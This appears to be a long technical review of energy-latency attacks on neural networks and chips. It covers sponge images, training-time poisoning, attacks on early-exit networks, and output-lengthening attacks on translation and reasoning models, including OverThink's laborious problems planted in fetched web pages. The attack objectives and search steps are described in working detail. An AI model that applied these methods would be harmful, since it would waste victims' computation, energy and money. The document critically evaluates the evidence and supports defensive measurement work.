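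At most 81.1% of DenseNet-161's values can be non-zero, which is only 8% more than on a photograph. Simulated energy rose slightly faster than the number of non-zero values, so the maximum energy increase is probably nearer 10% than 41%. On DenseNet-121, the search's best image made 82.6% of values non-zero, out of a possible 82.9%, so a cleverer attacker could not have done noticeably better.

The results for ResNet-18 and MobileNet leave more room for stronger attacks. A better search might find images several times as effective, though still below 15% and 22%, respectively. But such images may not exist, because the method checks each activation separately, and an image that switches one on may switch another off.

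Shumailov and colleagues assumed full-precision numbers. Low-precision arithmetic on real chips would lower the maximum, because it rounds many small values to zero. However, a compression format that takes up extra space when there are no zeros, like the hypothetical 12-bit one described earlier, could push a real chip's ratio above 1.

### What an expensive image looks like

Some ordinary photographs come close to the best sponge images. On ResNet-18, pictures of greenhouses and howler monkeys left the fewest zeros on average, and pictures of aircraft wings and spotlights left the most. The ranking was similar across related networks. An attacker could waste energy by sending a stream of greenhouse pictures, without searching for inputs or knowing anything about the model. The waste would be slight, because the averages for different classes differ by only about two percentage points.

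Müller and Quiring's 2024 work on uniform inputs offers an explanation of why sponge images work. The key ingredient is flat areas of colour. Many of a network's filters respond to edges, so on a flat area they output a value near zero. Most image networks then apply batch normalisation, which subtracts the average value that the filter produced during training, divides by the spread, and applies a learned scale and shift:

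y = scale × (x − average) / spread + shift

Suppose the filter's output x is 0, the training average is −0.5, the spread and scale are 1, and the shift is 0. Then y is 0.5, and the ReLU passes it on at every point of the flat area because it is positive. If the average were +0.5, y would be −0.5 and the ReLU would set the whole area to zero.

Whether a flat area of an image activates a filter thus depends on values fixed during training. In the networks that Müller and Quiring studied, flat images produced fewer zeros overall, about as few as the images from computationally intensive searches. The gains stay small with every method because the architecture and its normalisation settings, which a longer search can't change, determine how many filters a flat area can activate.

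Somewhat unexpectedly, wings and spotlights, which usually appear against plain backgrounds, were the classes that used the least energy on ResNet-18. The colour of the background may matter, since filters respond to colour as well as edges.

Images designed to raise energy use can also work on networks they weren't made for. When Shumailov and colleagues moved these sponge images from one image network to another, the share of non-zero values was usually higher than with photographs, by up to two percentage points. The exception was MobileNet, where transferred images produced slightly fewer non-zero values than photographs did. All the transferred images produced more non-zero values than random noise, but this is a weak comparison because noise produces fewer than photographs do.

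### Tampering with the model

An attacker who can change the model has a far easier task, because they can also change the numbers that limit how much an image can affect energy use.

SkipSponge, an attack by te Lintelo and colleagues, raises the biases of a trained model, which are constants that each layer adds to its results before the ReLU. Suppose a layer produces −0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. The ReLU would turn the first two into zeros, which the chip could skip. Raising the bias by 0.4 changes the values to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, leaving no zeros to skip. The attacker has to do this without spoiling the model's answers. SkipSponge increased energy use by 1.4% to 13.1%, depending on the model. Te Lintelo and colleagues also tried the original sponge images on vision models and could not reproduce the reported increases, which is another reason to treat the 3% figure with caution.

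Sponge poisoning does more damage, but the attacker has to interfere with training. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a model and then checks only its accuracy. It also considers federated learning, in which many participants train one model together and some may be hostile. The resulting model uses more energy on every input, so the attacker doesn't need to send any inputs.

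Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error. The attacker's version adds a reward for non-zero activations:

minimise (error on all training examples) − λ × (activity on a few of them)

A larger λ makes the model more wasteful but eventually less accurate. Activity here means the number of non-zero values. Since a count has no useful gradient, Cinà and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation, in which each activation a contributes

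a² / (a² + σ)

where σ is a very small number. This is 0 when a is 0 and close to 1 otherwise. The activations 0, 0 and 6 from the earlier example score about 1, and 2, 2 and 2 score about 3, so the approximation prefers the set that costs more to process.

The older objective, which rewards large activations, gives the opposite of the correct result in this example, and it is almost entirely ineffective for poisoning a model. In twelve tests it never raised energy use by more than 1%, and in several it lowered it. On a dataset of celebrity faces it also sharply reduced accuracy in some cases, once from 77% to 19%.

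Cinà and colleagues used the new objective to train two networks on three sets of small images, then measured the results with the 2021 simulator. The table compares the largest increases they measured with the maximum possible given each clean model's energy ratio.

| Network and images | Energy ratio, clean model | Ceiling | Increase after poisoning | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
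| VGG16, faces | 0.627 | 59% | 57% | 95% |
| ResNet-18, faces | 0.673 | 49% | 46% | 94% |
| VGG16, traffic signs | 0.708 | 41% | 35% | 85% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 0.767 | 30% | 26% | 86% |
| VGG16, everyday objects | 0.689 | 45% | 30% | 66% |
| ResNet-18, everyday objects | 0.749 | 34% | 23% | 69% |

Poisoning eliminated between two thirds and nearly all of the simulated chip's energy savings. Accuracy fell by at most 1.8 percentage points in these six cases, and it rose on the face images. The attacker needed to control only a small part of the training, since applying the reward to 5% of the examples worked about as well as applying it to 15%.

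Poisoning can't exceed the ceiling either, but its results differ sharply from those of sponge images. The best sponge images recovered between 5% and 21% of the ceiling on the four networks in the earlier table.

A customer would struggle to detect the damage by comparing energy use with a fixed standard. Clean models in these tests had ratios from 0.627 to 0.767 depending on the network and the images, so nobody knows how much energy a particular model should use until someone trains a clean version. An attacker can also choose λ to stay under any limit the customer sets. Cinà and colleagues found that further training with the sign of λ reversed repairs a poisoned model, but a customer who outsourced training because of its cost may be unable to afford more.

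These results cover only the energy half of the paper's title and apply only to a chip that skips zeros. Other researchers have since tested poisoned models on phones.

### What happens on processors and GPUs

The increases cited so far from the 2021 simulator all depend on its assumptions about hardware. Measurements on commercial chips are fewer and harder to interpret.

Shumailov and colleagues measured MobileNet's energy use on an Intel server processor. To keep temperature from distorting the readings, they first ran about 30,000 images, until the chip's temperature was steady, and shuffled the photographs, noise and sponge images together. Processing the sponge images took 1.5% more energy. The difference became statistically clear after about 100 readings of each kind of image, or about three times as many if the temperature had not settled.

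The 1.5% may overstate the increase over photographs, which is the comparison that matters. In the same sentence, the paper reports that sponge images use over 7% more energy on the simulated chip. Its results table shows an increase of 2.9% over photographs and 8.3% over random noise, so the 7% looks like a comparison with noise. If the 1.5% is too, the increase over photographs must be less than 1.5%.

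This processor has no special circuits for skipping zeros in this kind of arithmetic, so the tiny increase in energy use probably comes from switching. The increase also undercuts the paper's statement that only devices that skip individual zeros are vulnerable. There are no comparable figures for the graphics card because its readings were too noisy. The paper's summary of this section claims that GPU energy readings differed significantly between ordinary and sponge images, but the appendix it cites contains the processor result and says that the GPU could not be evaluated.

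*FEATUREBLEED* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026), a study of data theft, provides evidence from newer chips. It considers services that look up private records while answering a request. For example, a hospital's system might receive a patient number, fetch the patient's history, and return only a prediction. The history affects how many activations are zero, and so how long the answer takes. The researchers used reply times to guess which of ten surgical procedures a patient had undergone. They were right 61% of the time on an Intel processor, with or without AMX, its built-in matrix unit, and 70% on Nvidia's A100, a datacentre GPU. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

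Asher and colleagues also measured energy on AMX. One matrix instruction used 12 nanojoules when all its input values were zero and 15 when every bit was one, or 25% more. The gap persisted with the clock locked, so frequency scaling didn't cause it. They take this as proof of zero-skipping and put the extra energy used by turning the feature off at 25%.

Neither conclusion follows from the energy figures alone. The figures come from two different sets of inputs, not from the same inputs with skipping on and off. Less switching in the circuits would explain a gap of this size as well as skipping does, and an instruction that skipped all its multiplications would probably save more than a fifth of its energy. The case for skipping therefore depends on the timing results. The paper also estimates that turning zero-skipping off would double the running time. If this estimate and the 25% energy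 difference described the same work, turning skipping off would have to cut the chip's average power by more than a third while the chip did more arithmetic, which is hard to believe.

The 25% isn't a maximum either, because both sets of inputs were constant and the input wires never changed value. Varying inputs would cause more switching, so someone designing an image to attack a chip that doesn't skip zeros would vary the values as well as avoid zeros. None of the sponge searches described so far tried to vary the values.

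Asher and colleagues propose a defence that delays every reply until the longest possible running time has passed, so that all replies take equally long. On hospital records, this made replies 7.24% slower on average across the three types of hardware. If the longest time they allowed for was the slowest one they observed, the slowest record took only about 7% longer than the average record. Nobody had designed those records to be slow, so this rough estimate suggests that ordinary variation in content changes running time by only a few per cent.

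Asher and colleagues report an average difference of 10,000 clock cycles between inputs for the A100 GPU's matrix instruction, which is about 7 microseconds at the chip's top speed of 1.41 GHz. They don't give the total running time, so the difference can't be expressed as a percentage, and they didn't measure the GPU's energy. They reported their findings to Intel and Nvidia, and say both companies confirmed them and recommended software defences.

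### Skipping on a GPU and on an FPGA

Ahmad, Zhen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse by Command* that GPUs gain almost nothing from skipping arithmetic, even when what to skip is known in advance. They built a network that steers a simulated car using a camera image and one of six commands, such as "turn left" or "brake". Each command needs only part of the network, so they trained a small helper network to choose which blocks of 16 channels to run for each command. This removed 66% to 76% of the arithmetic.

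Skipping blocks of a neural network made it run faster on one chip and slower on another. An FPGA with circuits designed for the purpose checks one bit per block and, if the bit is set to skip, fetches no weights and does no arithmetic for that block. Its running time fell from 9.12 milliseconds to between 3.74 and 4.44, depending on the command. On an RTX 4090 D, a high-end Nvidia graphics card, the running time rose from 0.44 milliseconds to 0.54, because the software calculated every value and then multiplied the unwanted ones by zero.

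Ahmad and colleagues also ran a comparison that was fairer to the GPU. For each command they built a smaller network containing only the channels it needed, so the GPU had no masks to apply and no gaps in its data. The GPU was only 1.03 times faster, although about three quarters of the main arithmetic was gone. With one image at a time, it used less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity, and most of the 0.44 milliseconds was spent starting each step and moving data.

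This reconciles much of the evidence. A GPU that spends nearly all its time on work unaffected by zeros saves little from them, so an attacker can do little harm by removing them. It also shows how a timing difference can help an attacker steal data but be too small for denial of service. Seven microseconds may be enough to distinguish two hospital records over repeated queries, but it would lengthen a 0.44-millisecond run by only 1.6%.

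On the FPGA, the saving is large, but images can't affect it because the command decides which blocks run, and the car's software sets the command. An attacker who could choose commands would gain little, since the slowest takes only 19% longer than the fastest. To eliminate the whole saving, an attacker would have to change the stored list of blocks, which would make each run 2.1 to 2.4 times as long. Controlling the skipping with a short list of commands instead of the values in the image is therefore a promising way to protect the energy saving from outsiders.

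This study's energy results are weaker than its timing results. Ahmad and colleagues report that energy per image fell from 263 to between 108 and 128 millijoules, but they calculated this by multiplying the running time by 28.8 watts, a figure from the chip's design software, so energy necessarily fell by the same percentage as time. For the GPU, they multiplied the running time by its maximum power, 425 watts, and got up to 187 millijoules. The GPU was using under 1% of its arithmetic capacity, so it may have drawn much less than its maximum. If it drew less than about 245 watts, it used less energy than the FPGA did on its fastest command.

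None of these GPU experiments tested switching. Richter and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues give good reasons why GPUs can't easily skip scattered zeros, but both arguments are about time. The energy equation still applies when a GPU carries out every multiplication, and fewer wires flip when values are zero. The values in an input may therefore change a GPU's energy use without changing its speed.

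Richter and colleagues point out that newer language models have largely replaced ReLU with smoother functions, which don't naturally produce zeros. A chip that skips zeros therefore saves little energy on these models, and an attacker can add almost nothing to their energy use by preventing the skipping. Designers who reintroduce zeros to save energy, as Richter and colleagues do, would also make the models vulnerable to this attack again.

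### Chips whose energy follows activity

Spiking neural networks are the clearest case in which an input's content should affect energy use. Their neurons communicate through brief pulses called spikes, which a neuron sends only when enough input has built up. On neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi, each spike triggers an operation at every connection it reaches.

*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* tests two attacks on three spiking neural networks. One network recognises handwritten digits seen by an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full frames. Another recognises spoken digits, and the third recognises hand gestures. Both attacks assume the attacker has the network's weights.

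The stronger attack designs a separate disturbance for each input. It increased the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 on handwritten digits, 1.6 on speech and 2.6 on gestures, and the network gave the same answer at least 98% of the time. But the attacker has to run a long optimisation for every input after it leaves the sensor and before it reaches the chip, which wouldn't be possible on a device working in real time. The paper treats the attack mainly as an upper bound.

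The other attack uses one fixed pattern for all inputs. The attacker computes the pattern once, in about a minute, from ten training examples per class. It might reach the device through a fixed light in front of the camera or a tampered sensor driver. The attack raised the number of operations by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24, and it was easier to notice because accuracy dropped by 5.6 to 10.4 percentage points.

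These factors are ratios of operation counts. To estimate energy, the paper multiplies the counts by 23.6 picojoules, the published energy per operation on the first Loihi chip. This estimate leaves out static power, which the chip draws whether or not any neuron fires, so the energy factors for the whole chip must be smaller.

Richter and colleagues treat the Loihi 2 chip as drawing roughly constant power, so its energy use depends on how long it runs and not directly on how many spikes it handles. Under that assumption, an attack that adds spikes without lengthening the run would waste almost no energy. Loihi 2 has one mode in which each step takes a fixed time and another in which each step lasts as long as its workload requires. Extra activity could lengthen a run only in the second mode, which Richter and colleagues use for generating text.

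The absolute amounts are also small. The fixed pattern adds an estimated 0.8 millijoules to each inference on gestures. A device that continuously recognised one gesture per second would use about 70 extra joules a day. That is around 2% of a one-watt-hour battery, about the size in a small smartwatch, and a negligible share of a phone's.

The paper's results don't support its claim that an attacker can drive activity arbitrarily close to saturation, where every neuron fires at every step. The strongest attack raised the number of spikes 2.5-fold on average, and the paper describes ordinary inputs as extremely sparse, so activity probably stayed far from saturation. The maximum possible increase is much larger on a chip like this than on the simulated image chip, but nobody has shown how much of it an attacker can achieve.

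### The measurement that is missing

Side by side, the results from different hardware measure quite different things:

| Hardware | What changed | Effect | How the researchers got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chip with zero-skipping | Sponge images instead of photographs | 2–4% more energy | Simulation |
| Intel server processor | Sponge images | 1.5% more energy | Measured, comparison unclear |
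| GeForce 1080 Ti | Sponge images | Hidden by noise above 15% | Measured |
| Intel AMX | Every bit one instead of zero | 25% more energy per instruction | Measured |
| Nvidia A100 | Values in the matrices | 10,000 cycles | Time only |
| RTX 4090 D | About 75% of convolution removed | 1.03 times faster | Time only |
| FPGA with block skipping | 66–76% of arithmetic removed | 2.1–2.4 times faster | Time measured, energy estimated |
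| Loihi 1 | Sponge inputs to a spiking network | 1.09–2.6 times the operations | Counted, energy estimated |

This table lacks a direct measurement of energy on a current GPU or phone processor running the same network on different inputs of the same size. Such a measurement would not be especially difficult, and it would be best to test the extremes before the attacks. A tester could feed the chip's matrix unit all zeros, then random numbers with no zeros, and record the energy for an equal number of operations. If the two results differed by only 5%, the choice of image could not matter much on that chip, so there would be no need to search for attack images.

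If the gap were large, the tester would move on to a complete network with photographs, flat images and sponge images. The test should run once with the clock locked and once with normal frequency scaling. With the clock locked, a change in both time and energy would point to skipping, and a change in energy alone would point to switching. The run with normal scaling would show what a user experiences, including any slowdown caused by heat. The chip's own sensor may sample too slowly to catch a run of a few milliseconds, so a meter on the power supply would be better, and processing images in long batches would also help.

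Taking more readings can overcome measurement noise. A standard rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 × (noise / effect)² readings. With noise of 15% and an effect of 3%, that is 16 × 25, or 400 readings per group. Detecting an effect of 1% would take 3,600. Readings from a hot chip aren't independent of each other, so a careful tester would want several times as many, but at a fraction of a second each they would still take less than a day.

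## How far can an input increase the amount of computation?

An image classifier does the same multiplications for every picture, which is the main reason the best sponge images raised its energy use by only a few per cent. Some newer networks save more energy by skipping whole layers or stopping early when an input looks easy. This should help even on chips that can't skip scattered zeros, such as GPUs, because leaving out a whole layer saves time. An attacker who forces these networks to run every layer could therefore undo much larger savings.

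A multi-exit network has small classifiers attached at several points along its length. After each one, the software checks how confident the prediction is and stops if it is confident enough. Suppose the whole network uses 100 millijoules per image. Half of the images leave at an exit that costs 20, another 30% leave at one that costs 50, and the remaining 20% go through to the end. The average is

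0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 45 millijoules

An attacker who stops every image from leaving early raises the average to 100, or 2.2 times the usual energy. For an image that would have left at the first exit, the factor is 5. No image can use much more than 100, because the most the network can run is all of its layers plus the small exit classifiers. Under attack, a network with exits can therefore use slightly more energy than one built without them. As with skipping zeros, the largest possible factor is 1 / (1 − s), where s is the average share of the work saved, but exits often save a much larger share than skipping zeros does.

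### Forcing a network to run every layer

The earliest attack on this kind of saving targeted networks that skip some of their middle layers. In SkipNet, for example, a small gate before each block of layers computes a number, and the block runs only if that number reaches a threshold. *ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) searches for small changes to an image that push more of these numbers over the threshold. The paper reports that the attack restored up to 100% of the operations that the gates had saved.

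Two years later, Pan, Zheng and colleagues, in *GradAuto*, looked at why ILFO often fell short of 100%. One reason was that changing the image to open a closed gate could shut an open one, so the search went back and forth. They corrected each step so that it left the open gates alone, and they limited the sudden jumps that occurred whenever a gate opened. They also attacked ManiDP, a network that skips individual channels within a layer. The table gives their results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and converts them into increases in work.

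| Network | Work saved on ordinary images | Share of saving undone by ILFO | Share undone by GradAuto | Work under GradAuto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet | 15% | 81% | 100% | 1.18× |
| SkipNet, trained to skip more | 30% | 47% | 89% | 1.38× |
| ManiDP | 49% | 86% | 100% | 1.96× |

Undoing 100% of the saving on the standard SkipNet increases the work by only 18%, because the gates were saving only 15%. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract to undo the whole saving on average, but this isn't true of the second network in the table. All of these figures count arithmetic operations, so they don't measure the extra running time or energy use on a real chip.

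### DeepSloth

In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) introduced DeepSloth, the attack on multi-exit networks mentioned earlier as a test of edge devices that share a model with the cloud. They first tried existing attacks, which change an image slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. These ruined the accuracy but mostly didn't slow the network down, and some made it faster, because a network stops early when it is confident, even if its answer is wrong.

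DeepSloth therefore changes the goal of the search. It looks for a small alteration to the image that pushes every exit towards giving all classes the same probability, which is when an exit is least confident. With ten classes, each would get 10%, far below any sensible threshold for stopping. The attacker needs the network's parameters and some way to alter the image before it reaches the network, for example through a compromised camera.

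Hong and colleagues measured *efficacy*, a score between 0 and 1. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of images that have left the network against the share of the full model's computation used so far. Efficacy roughly equals the share of computation that the exits save, so a score of 0.77 means that an average image uses about 23% of the full model's computation. The table uses this relation to estimate how much the attacks increased computation. CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet is a harder dataset.

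| Network and images | Saving, ordinary images | Saving, DeepSloth | Saving, one fixed pattern | Work, DeepSloth | Work, fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 89% | 6% | 85% | 8.5× | 1.4× |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 83% | 1% | 73% | 5.8× | 1.6× |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 77% | 1% | 62% | 4.3× | 1.7× |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 64% | 6% | 58% | 2.6× | 1.2× |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 42% | 2% | 33% | 1.7× | 1.2× |
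| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 39% | 0% | 31% | 1.6× | 1.1× |

DeepSloth removed 90–100% of the benefit of early exits on every network. This increased computation by a factor of 1.6 to 8.5, depending on how much the early exits had been saving. The larger estimates are probably somewhat too high. They come from a curve that joins neighbouring exits with straight lines, as if images left gradually between them. This overstates the saving, especially on MSDNet, which has only six exits.

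The two attacks in the table also require very different amounts of computation from the attacker. DeepSloth computes a separate change for each image, which Hong and colleagues note takes more arithmetic than the victim spends on the image, so an attacker trying to waste the victim's electricity would use more of their own. The fixed pattern avoids this because the attacker computes it once and adds it to every image, but it increases the victim's work by a factor of 1.7 at most.

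Both versions are easy to notice in their standard form because they reduce accuracy. DeepSloth cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85–88% to 12–17%, where random guessing would give 10%. Hong and colleagues avoided most of this drop by targeting slightly uneven class probabilities that favoured the correct class. On VGG-16, this change kept accuracy at 81% and still removed nearly all of the saving.

Attackers without the target's parameters did less well, as with sponge examples. Images made on MSDNet reduced VGG-16's saving from 77% to 63%, or about 1.6 times the work. Images made on VGG-16 reduced MSDNet's saving only from 89% to 87%. Images made on MSDNet also reduced a SkipNet's saving from about 50% to 32%, even though SkipNet has no exits.

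A VGG-16 trained on DeepSloth attack images kept a saving of 44% under attack, compared with 1% for the undefended network, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 72% instead of 89%.

### Where the 11 milliseconds come from

In the edge-cloud test described earlier, DeepSloth made the average delay 22 times as long on CIFAR-10, but this increase depends on how often the device normally sends images to the cloud. It sends an image only if the first exit isn't confident, and the round trip takes 11 milliseconds. The device sent 5% of ordinary images on CIFAR-10 and 67% on Tiny ImageNet, which gives normal average delays of 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds. Under attack it sent 96% and 99.97%.

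These averages seem to count only the network trip, not the device's own computation. If that computation took even 2 milliseconds, the attack would raise the CIFAR-10 delay from about 2.5 to 12.6 milliseconds, a factor of 5 instead of 22. The abstract gives a range of 1.5 to 5 times for this test. In the body of the paper, that range compares the victim's delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image using a datacentre GPU, so it isn't a slowdown factor.

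In this test, an attack can cause at most one round trip per image. A designer can measure that round trip during normal operation, without knowing about DeepSloth.

### Dropped tokens and routed experts

Vision transformers, a type of image network, cut a picture into square patches and treat each one as a token. Some versions save work by dropping patches that seem uninformative, such as plain sky. An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into 16-pixel squares makes 196 tokens. If a network with 12 layers keeps all of them for three layers and half of them for the other nine, it processes about 62% as many tokens as it would without dropping any. An attacker who prevents the dropping can therefore increase the work by a factor of about 1.6, or more in the parts where every token interacts with every other.

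The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* lists SlowFormer, a 2024 attack that makes such networks recover the tokens they would have dropped. It also lists QuantAttack, a 2025 attack on vision transformers that choose their arithmetic precision while they run, which pushes them towards higher precision. Low precision is protected from this kind of attack only if engineers fix it before deployment.

A mixture-of-experts language model saves work by using only part of each layer for each token. Each layer contains several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and always uses two per token, so no prompt can make it use more. If the experts are on separate chips, an attacker can instead exploit how they share the hardware.

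Suppose a model has eight experts, each on its own chip, and the router sends each token to two of them. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then needs 2,000 expert evaluations. If the router spreads them evenly, each chip does 250. If it sends every token to the same two experts, two chips do 1,000 each while the other six sit idle. This stage then takes four times as long, although the total arithmetic hasn't changed. RepetitionCurse, an attack that uses repetitive prompts to cause this crowding, reportedly made Mixtral-8x7B 3.06 times as slow. A slowdown below 4 is expected if the experts account for most but not all of the running time, though it also depends on how the operator distributes the experts. Energy should rise by less than running time, because the idle chips still draw power but do no arithmetic.

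### One more pass for every token

A network with exits or gates can't do more computation than it takes to run all its layers. A language model that generates text has no such limit built into its design, because it runs all its layers for every token until it produces the end marker or reaches the maximum length set in the software.

*NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that slows translation software. It starts with an ordinary sentence and changes it as little as possible, so that the result still looks like something a person might type. The sponge texts that slowed Microsoft's translator came instead from an evolutionary search that started with random text. In one NMTSloth example, inserting a single letter into one word of a German sentence increased a public translation model's running time from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds, a factor of 23.

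The method is described most fully in a later extension, by Feng, Han and colleagues, in *LLMEffiChecker*, which applies it to other language models as well. At each step of writing, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the end marker. The attack tries to make this quantity small:

f = average over all steps of (probability of the end marker + probability of the token chosen)

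Reducing the first term delays the end. Reducing the second makes the model less sure of its usual translation, so that it is more likely to wander off into a longer one. The search then has three steps:

1. Calculate which token of the input has the most influence on f.
2. Make a list of small changes to that token, such as an extra character, a different token, or a word that keeps the sentence's grammar intact.
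3. Run the model on every changed sentence and keep the one with the longest output.

The extension adds a black-box version, which removes the sentence's tokens one at a time to find the one whose absence changes the output length most. It needs no access to the model's internals because the attacker can see how long each translation is.

Chen and colleagues tested three public translation models: Google's T5, one from the Allen Institute for AI and one from the Helsinki language technology group. Changing one character or token produced the following increases, converted here from the paper's percentages into factors.

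| | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a processor | 1.9× | 32.5× |
| Energy on a processor | 1.9× | 31.5× |
| Time on a GPU | 1.8× | 20.5× |
| Energy on a GPU | 1.7× | 16.3× |

On the GPU, the energy factor is smaller than the time factor at both ends of the range. Shumailov and colleagues found the opposite on their language models. The energy factor is plausibly smaller here because a GPU draws less power when writing tokens one at a time than when reading a prompt, so a longer answer adds a lot of time at lower power. The ranges don't prove this, since the extremes for time and energy might come from different models.

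Four existing methods for finding sentences that translation models get wrong did not produce sentences that slow the models down, just as the attacks on accuracy failed to slow multi-exit networks. A company that tests its model only for mistakes would therefore probably miss inputs that slow it down.

The researchers also ran the attack on phones, and report that altered sentences drained more than 30 times as much battery power as normal ones. This matches the top of the range for processors, so the phone test probably used a model or sentences on which the attack worked especially well. How quickly the attack would empty a battery also depends on how much charge an ordinary sentence uses. If that were 0.01%, an altered sentence would use 0.3%, and about 330 of them would empty the battery.

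Other groups have lengthened the output of image-captioning models, speech recognisers and models that answer questions about pictures. In each case the attack makes the model take more steps.

### What a factor of 30 measures

In the survey mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a maximum length of 500 to 600 tokens. Only 1,400 of the models specified a maximum, so about 98% of those that did were in this range. The maximum is there mainly to stop a model that gets stuck.

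The count gives every model equal weight, regardless of popularity. Google's two T5 models, which allowed 300 tokens, accounted for almost a third of the downloads among the ten most popular translators. These numbers also reflect each model's default settings, which a developer can change.

When an attack makes a model write until it reaches the maximum, the factor is roughly

maximum length / normal length

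In the German example, the slowdown was close to the ratio between the model's maximum output length and the length of a typical translation. The model was one of the Helsinki translators, with a maximum of 512 tokens. If the altered sentence produced 512 tokens in 20.382 seconds, each token took about 0.04 seconds. The 0.876 seconds for the original sentence would then be enough for 22 tokens, a normal length for a translated sentence. In a large collection of United Nations documents, Feng and colleagues found that the median English translation of a French sentence was 24 tokens. Dividing 512 by 24 gives a predicted factor of 21 without running any attack, and the measured factor was 23.

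The prediction assumes that all the time goes into writing tokens. If the model also needs 0.2 seconds to read the sentence, whatever happens next, then at 0.04 seconds per token the factor becomes

(0.2 + 512 × 0.04) / (0.2 + 24 × 0.04) = 17.8

Fixed overheads of this kind make the factor smaller than the simple ratio. In a long answer, each step also has to take more earlier text into account, which can make the factor larger than the ratio.

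The same attack on the same model can therefore increase computation by almost any factor, depending on the starting sentence and one configuration setting. The table uses lengths from the United Nations documents.

| Ordinary translation | Factor at a maximum of 200 tokens | Factor at a maximum of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens (a tenth of French–English sentences are this short or shorter) | 50× | 128× |
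| 24 tokens (median, French–English) | 8× | 21× |
| 52 tokens (nine tenths of French–English sentences are this short or shorter) | 4× | 10× |
| 179 tokens (longest, Chinese–English) | 1.1× | 2.9× |

The extension's abstract reports that average running times rose by 325% to 3,244%, or to 4 to 33 times their usual length, while its list of contributions gives a range that goes up to 12,536%, or 126 times. With a maximum of 512 tokens, a factor of 126 requires an ordinary answer of about 4 tokens. The larger figure may be correct, but it reflects the shortness of the ordinary answer more than the strength of the attack.

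Feng and colleagues argue that a low maximum isn't a practical remedy, and point out that a maximum of 42 tokens would cut off half of the Russian translations of Chinese sentences. But their table contains no translation longer than 180 tokens in any of its five language pairs, so a maximum of 200 would have left all of them intact and reduced the typical factor from 21 to 8.

The extension also surveyed more than 20,000 language models, whose settings vary much more than those of translators. Maximum lengths ranged from 8 to 16,896 tokens. About 31% of the models had no maximum in their settings file, in which case the standard software library stops after 20 tokens. An attacker can achieve very little under that limit, but a developer who wants useful answers will have raised it.

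### Chatbots and reasoning models

These factors do not apply to current chatbots, because both the maximum and the normal output length have changed. Some popular chat models in the survey allowed 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, but chatbots also write long answers without any attack. In the tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues, one ordinary prompt produced between 564 and 1,789 tokens. With a maximum of 4,096, the largest possible factor for that prompt would be between 2.3 and 7.3, compared with 21 for the translator.

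An attack on this chatbot would still waste more computation in absolute terms, even though the factor of increase is smaller. The attack on the translator adds about 490 tokens to a typical sentence, while an attack on this chatbot would add 2,300 to 3,500, and each token takes more computation on a larger model.

Reasoning models widen the range further because they write out many intermediate steps, which the user may never see, before they answer. Each token in these steps takes as much computation to generate as a token in the answer. Gu and colleagues cite a report of a single harmless-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. At the speed and power of the laptop GPU described earlier, which was running a small model, 30,000 tokens would take nearly four minutes and use about 7,800 joules.

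The normal amount of computation for such a model is hard to define because legitimate questions need very different numbers of tokens. A question about a capital city might need 300 tokens and a difficult mathematics problem 10,000, so an attack that produces 30,000 uses 100 times as many as the first but only 3 times as many as the second. Translation models have less of this difficulty because the length of a translation roughly follows the length of the original.

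Some reports on reasoning models instead divide the number of output tokens by the number of prompt tokens. This ratio is useful to an attacker who pays by the token, but it doesn't measure amplification in the sense used here, because a ten-token question with a thousand-token answer scores 100 even when there is no attack.

OverThink, an attack from 2025, targets the many applications that fetch web pages or documents and give them to the model along with the user's question. The attacker hides an unrelated but laborious problem in a page that the application is likely to fetch. The model works on both the problem and the question, and the user still receives a sensible answer. Because the question stays the same, researchers can isolate the attack's effect by comparing the number of reasoning tokens with and without the altered page.

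In OverThink, the attacker only has to publish a page, and ordinary customers then use their own accounts to send the requests that cause the extra computation. Limiting how many requests each customer may send therefore doesn't restrict the attacker, who sends none. The customer may also have to pay for the extra computation if the provider charges for reasoning tokens.

ReasoningBomb (2026) returns to the direct attack, in which the attacker writes the prompt. It searches for short natural-language prompts that keep a reasoning model working for as long as possible. Because these prompts read like ordinary puzzles, a filter that looks for nonsense text or strange characters is unlikely to catch them. Like NMTSloth, the two attacks are limited by the number of tokens the operator allows per request.

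### Ceilings that engineers can calculate

Planning for the worst input is much easier with multi-exit networks and text generators than with sponge images. An engineer can calculate how much computation it takes to run every layer of a multi-exit network, or to write the maximum number of tokens, without finding an input that causes it. Nobody knows which image uses the most energy on a chip that skips zeros.

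Planning for the worst case can be costly, though, and it limits the benefit of early exits. Suppose a camera has a deadline of 60 milliseconds per frame, and its network takes 45 milliseconds on average but 100 when every layer runs. Ordinary images that are hard to classify will miss the deadline even without an attack. If every frame has to be on time, the designer needs a chip fast enough for the full network, and early exits then save electricity but not hardware.

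A 30-fold increase in computation for a text model mostly reflects the model's maximum output length. Two papers that report factors of 8 and 21 may describe equally effective attacks on models with different maximums. Readers can tell only if the papers also give the maximum and normal output lengths.

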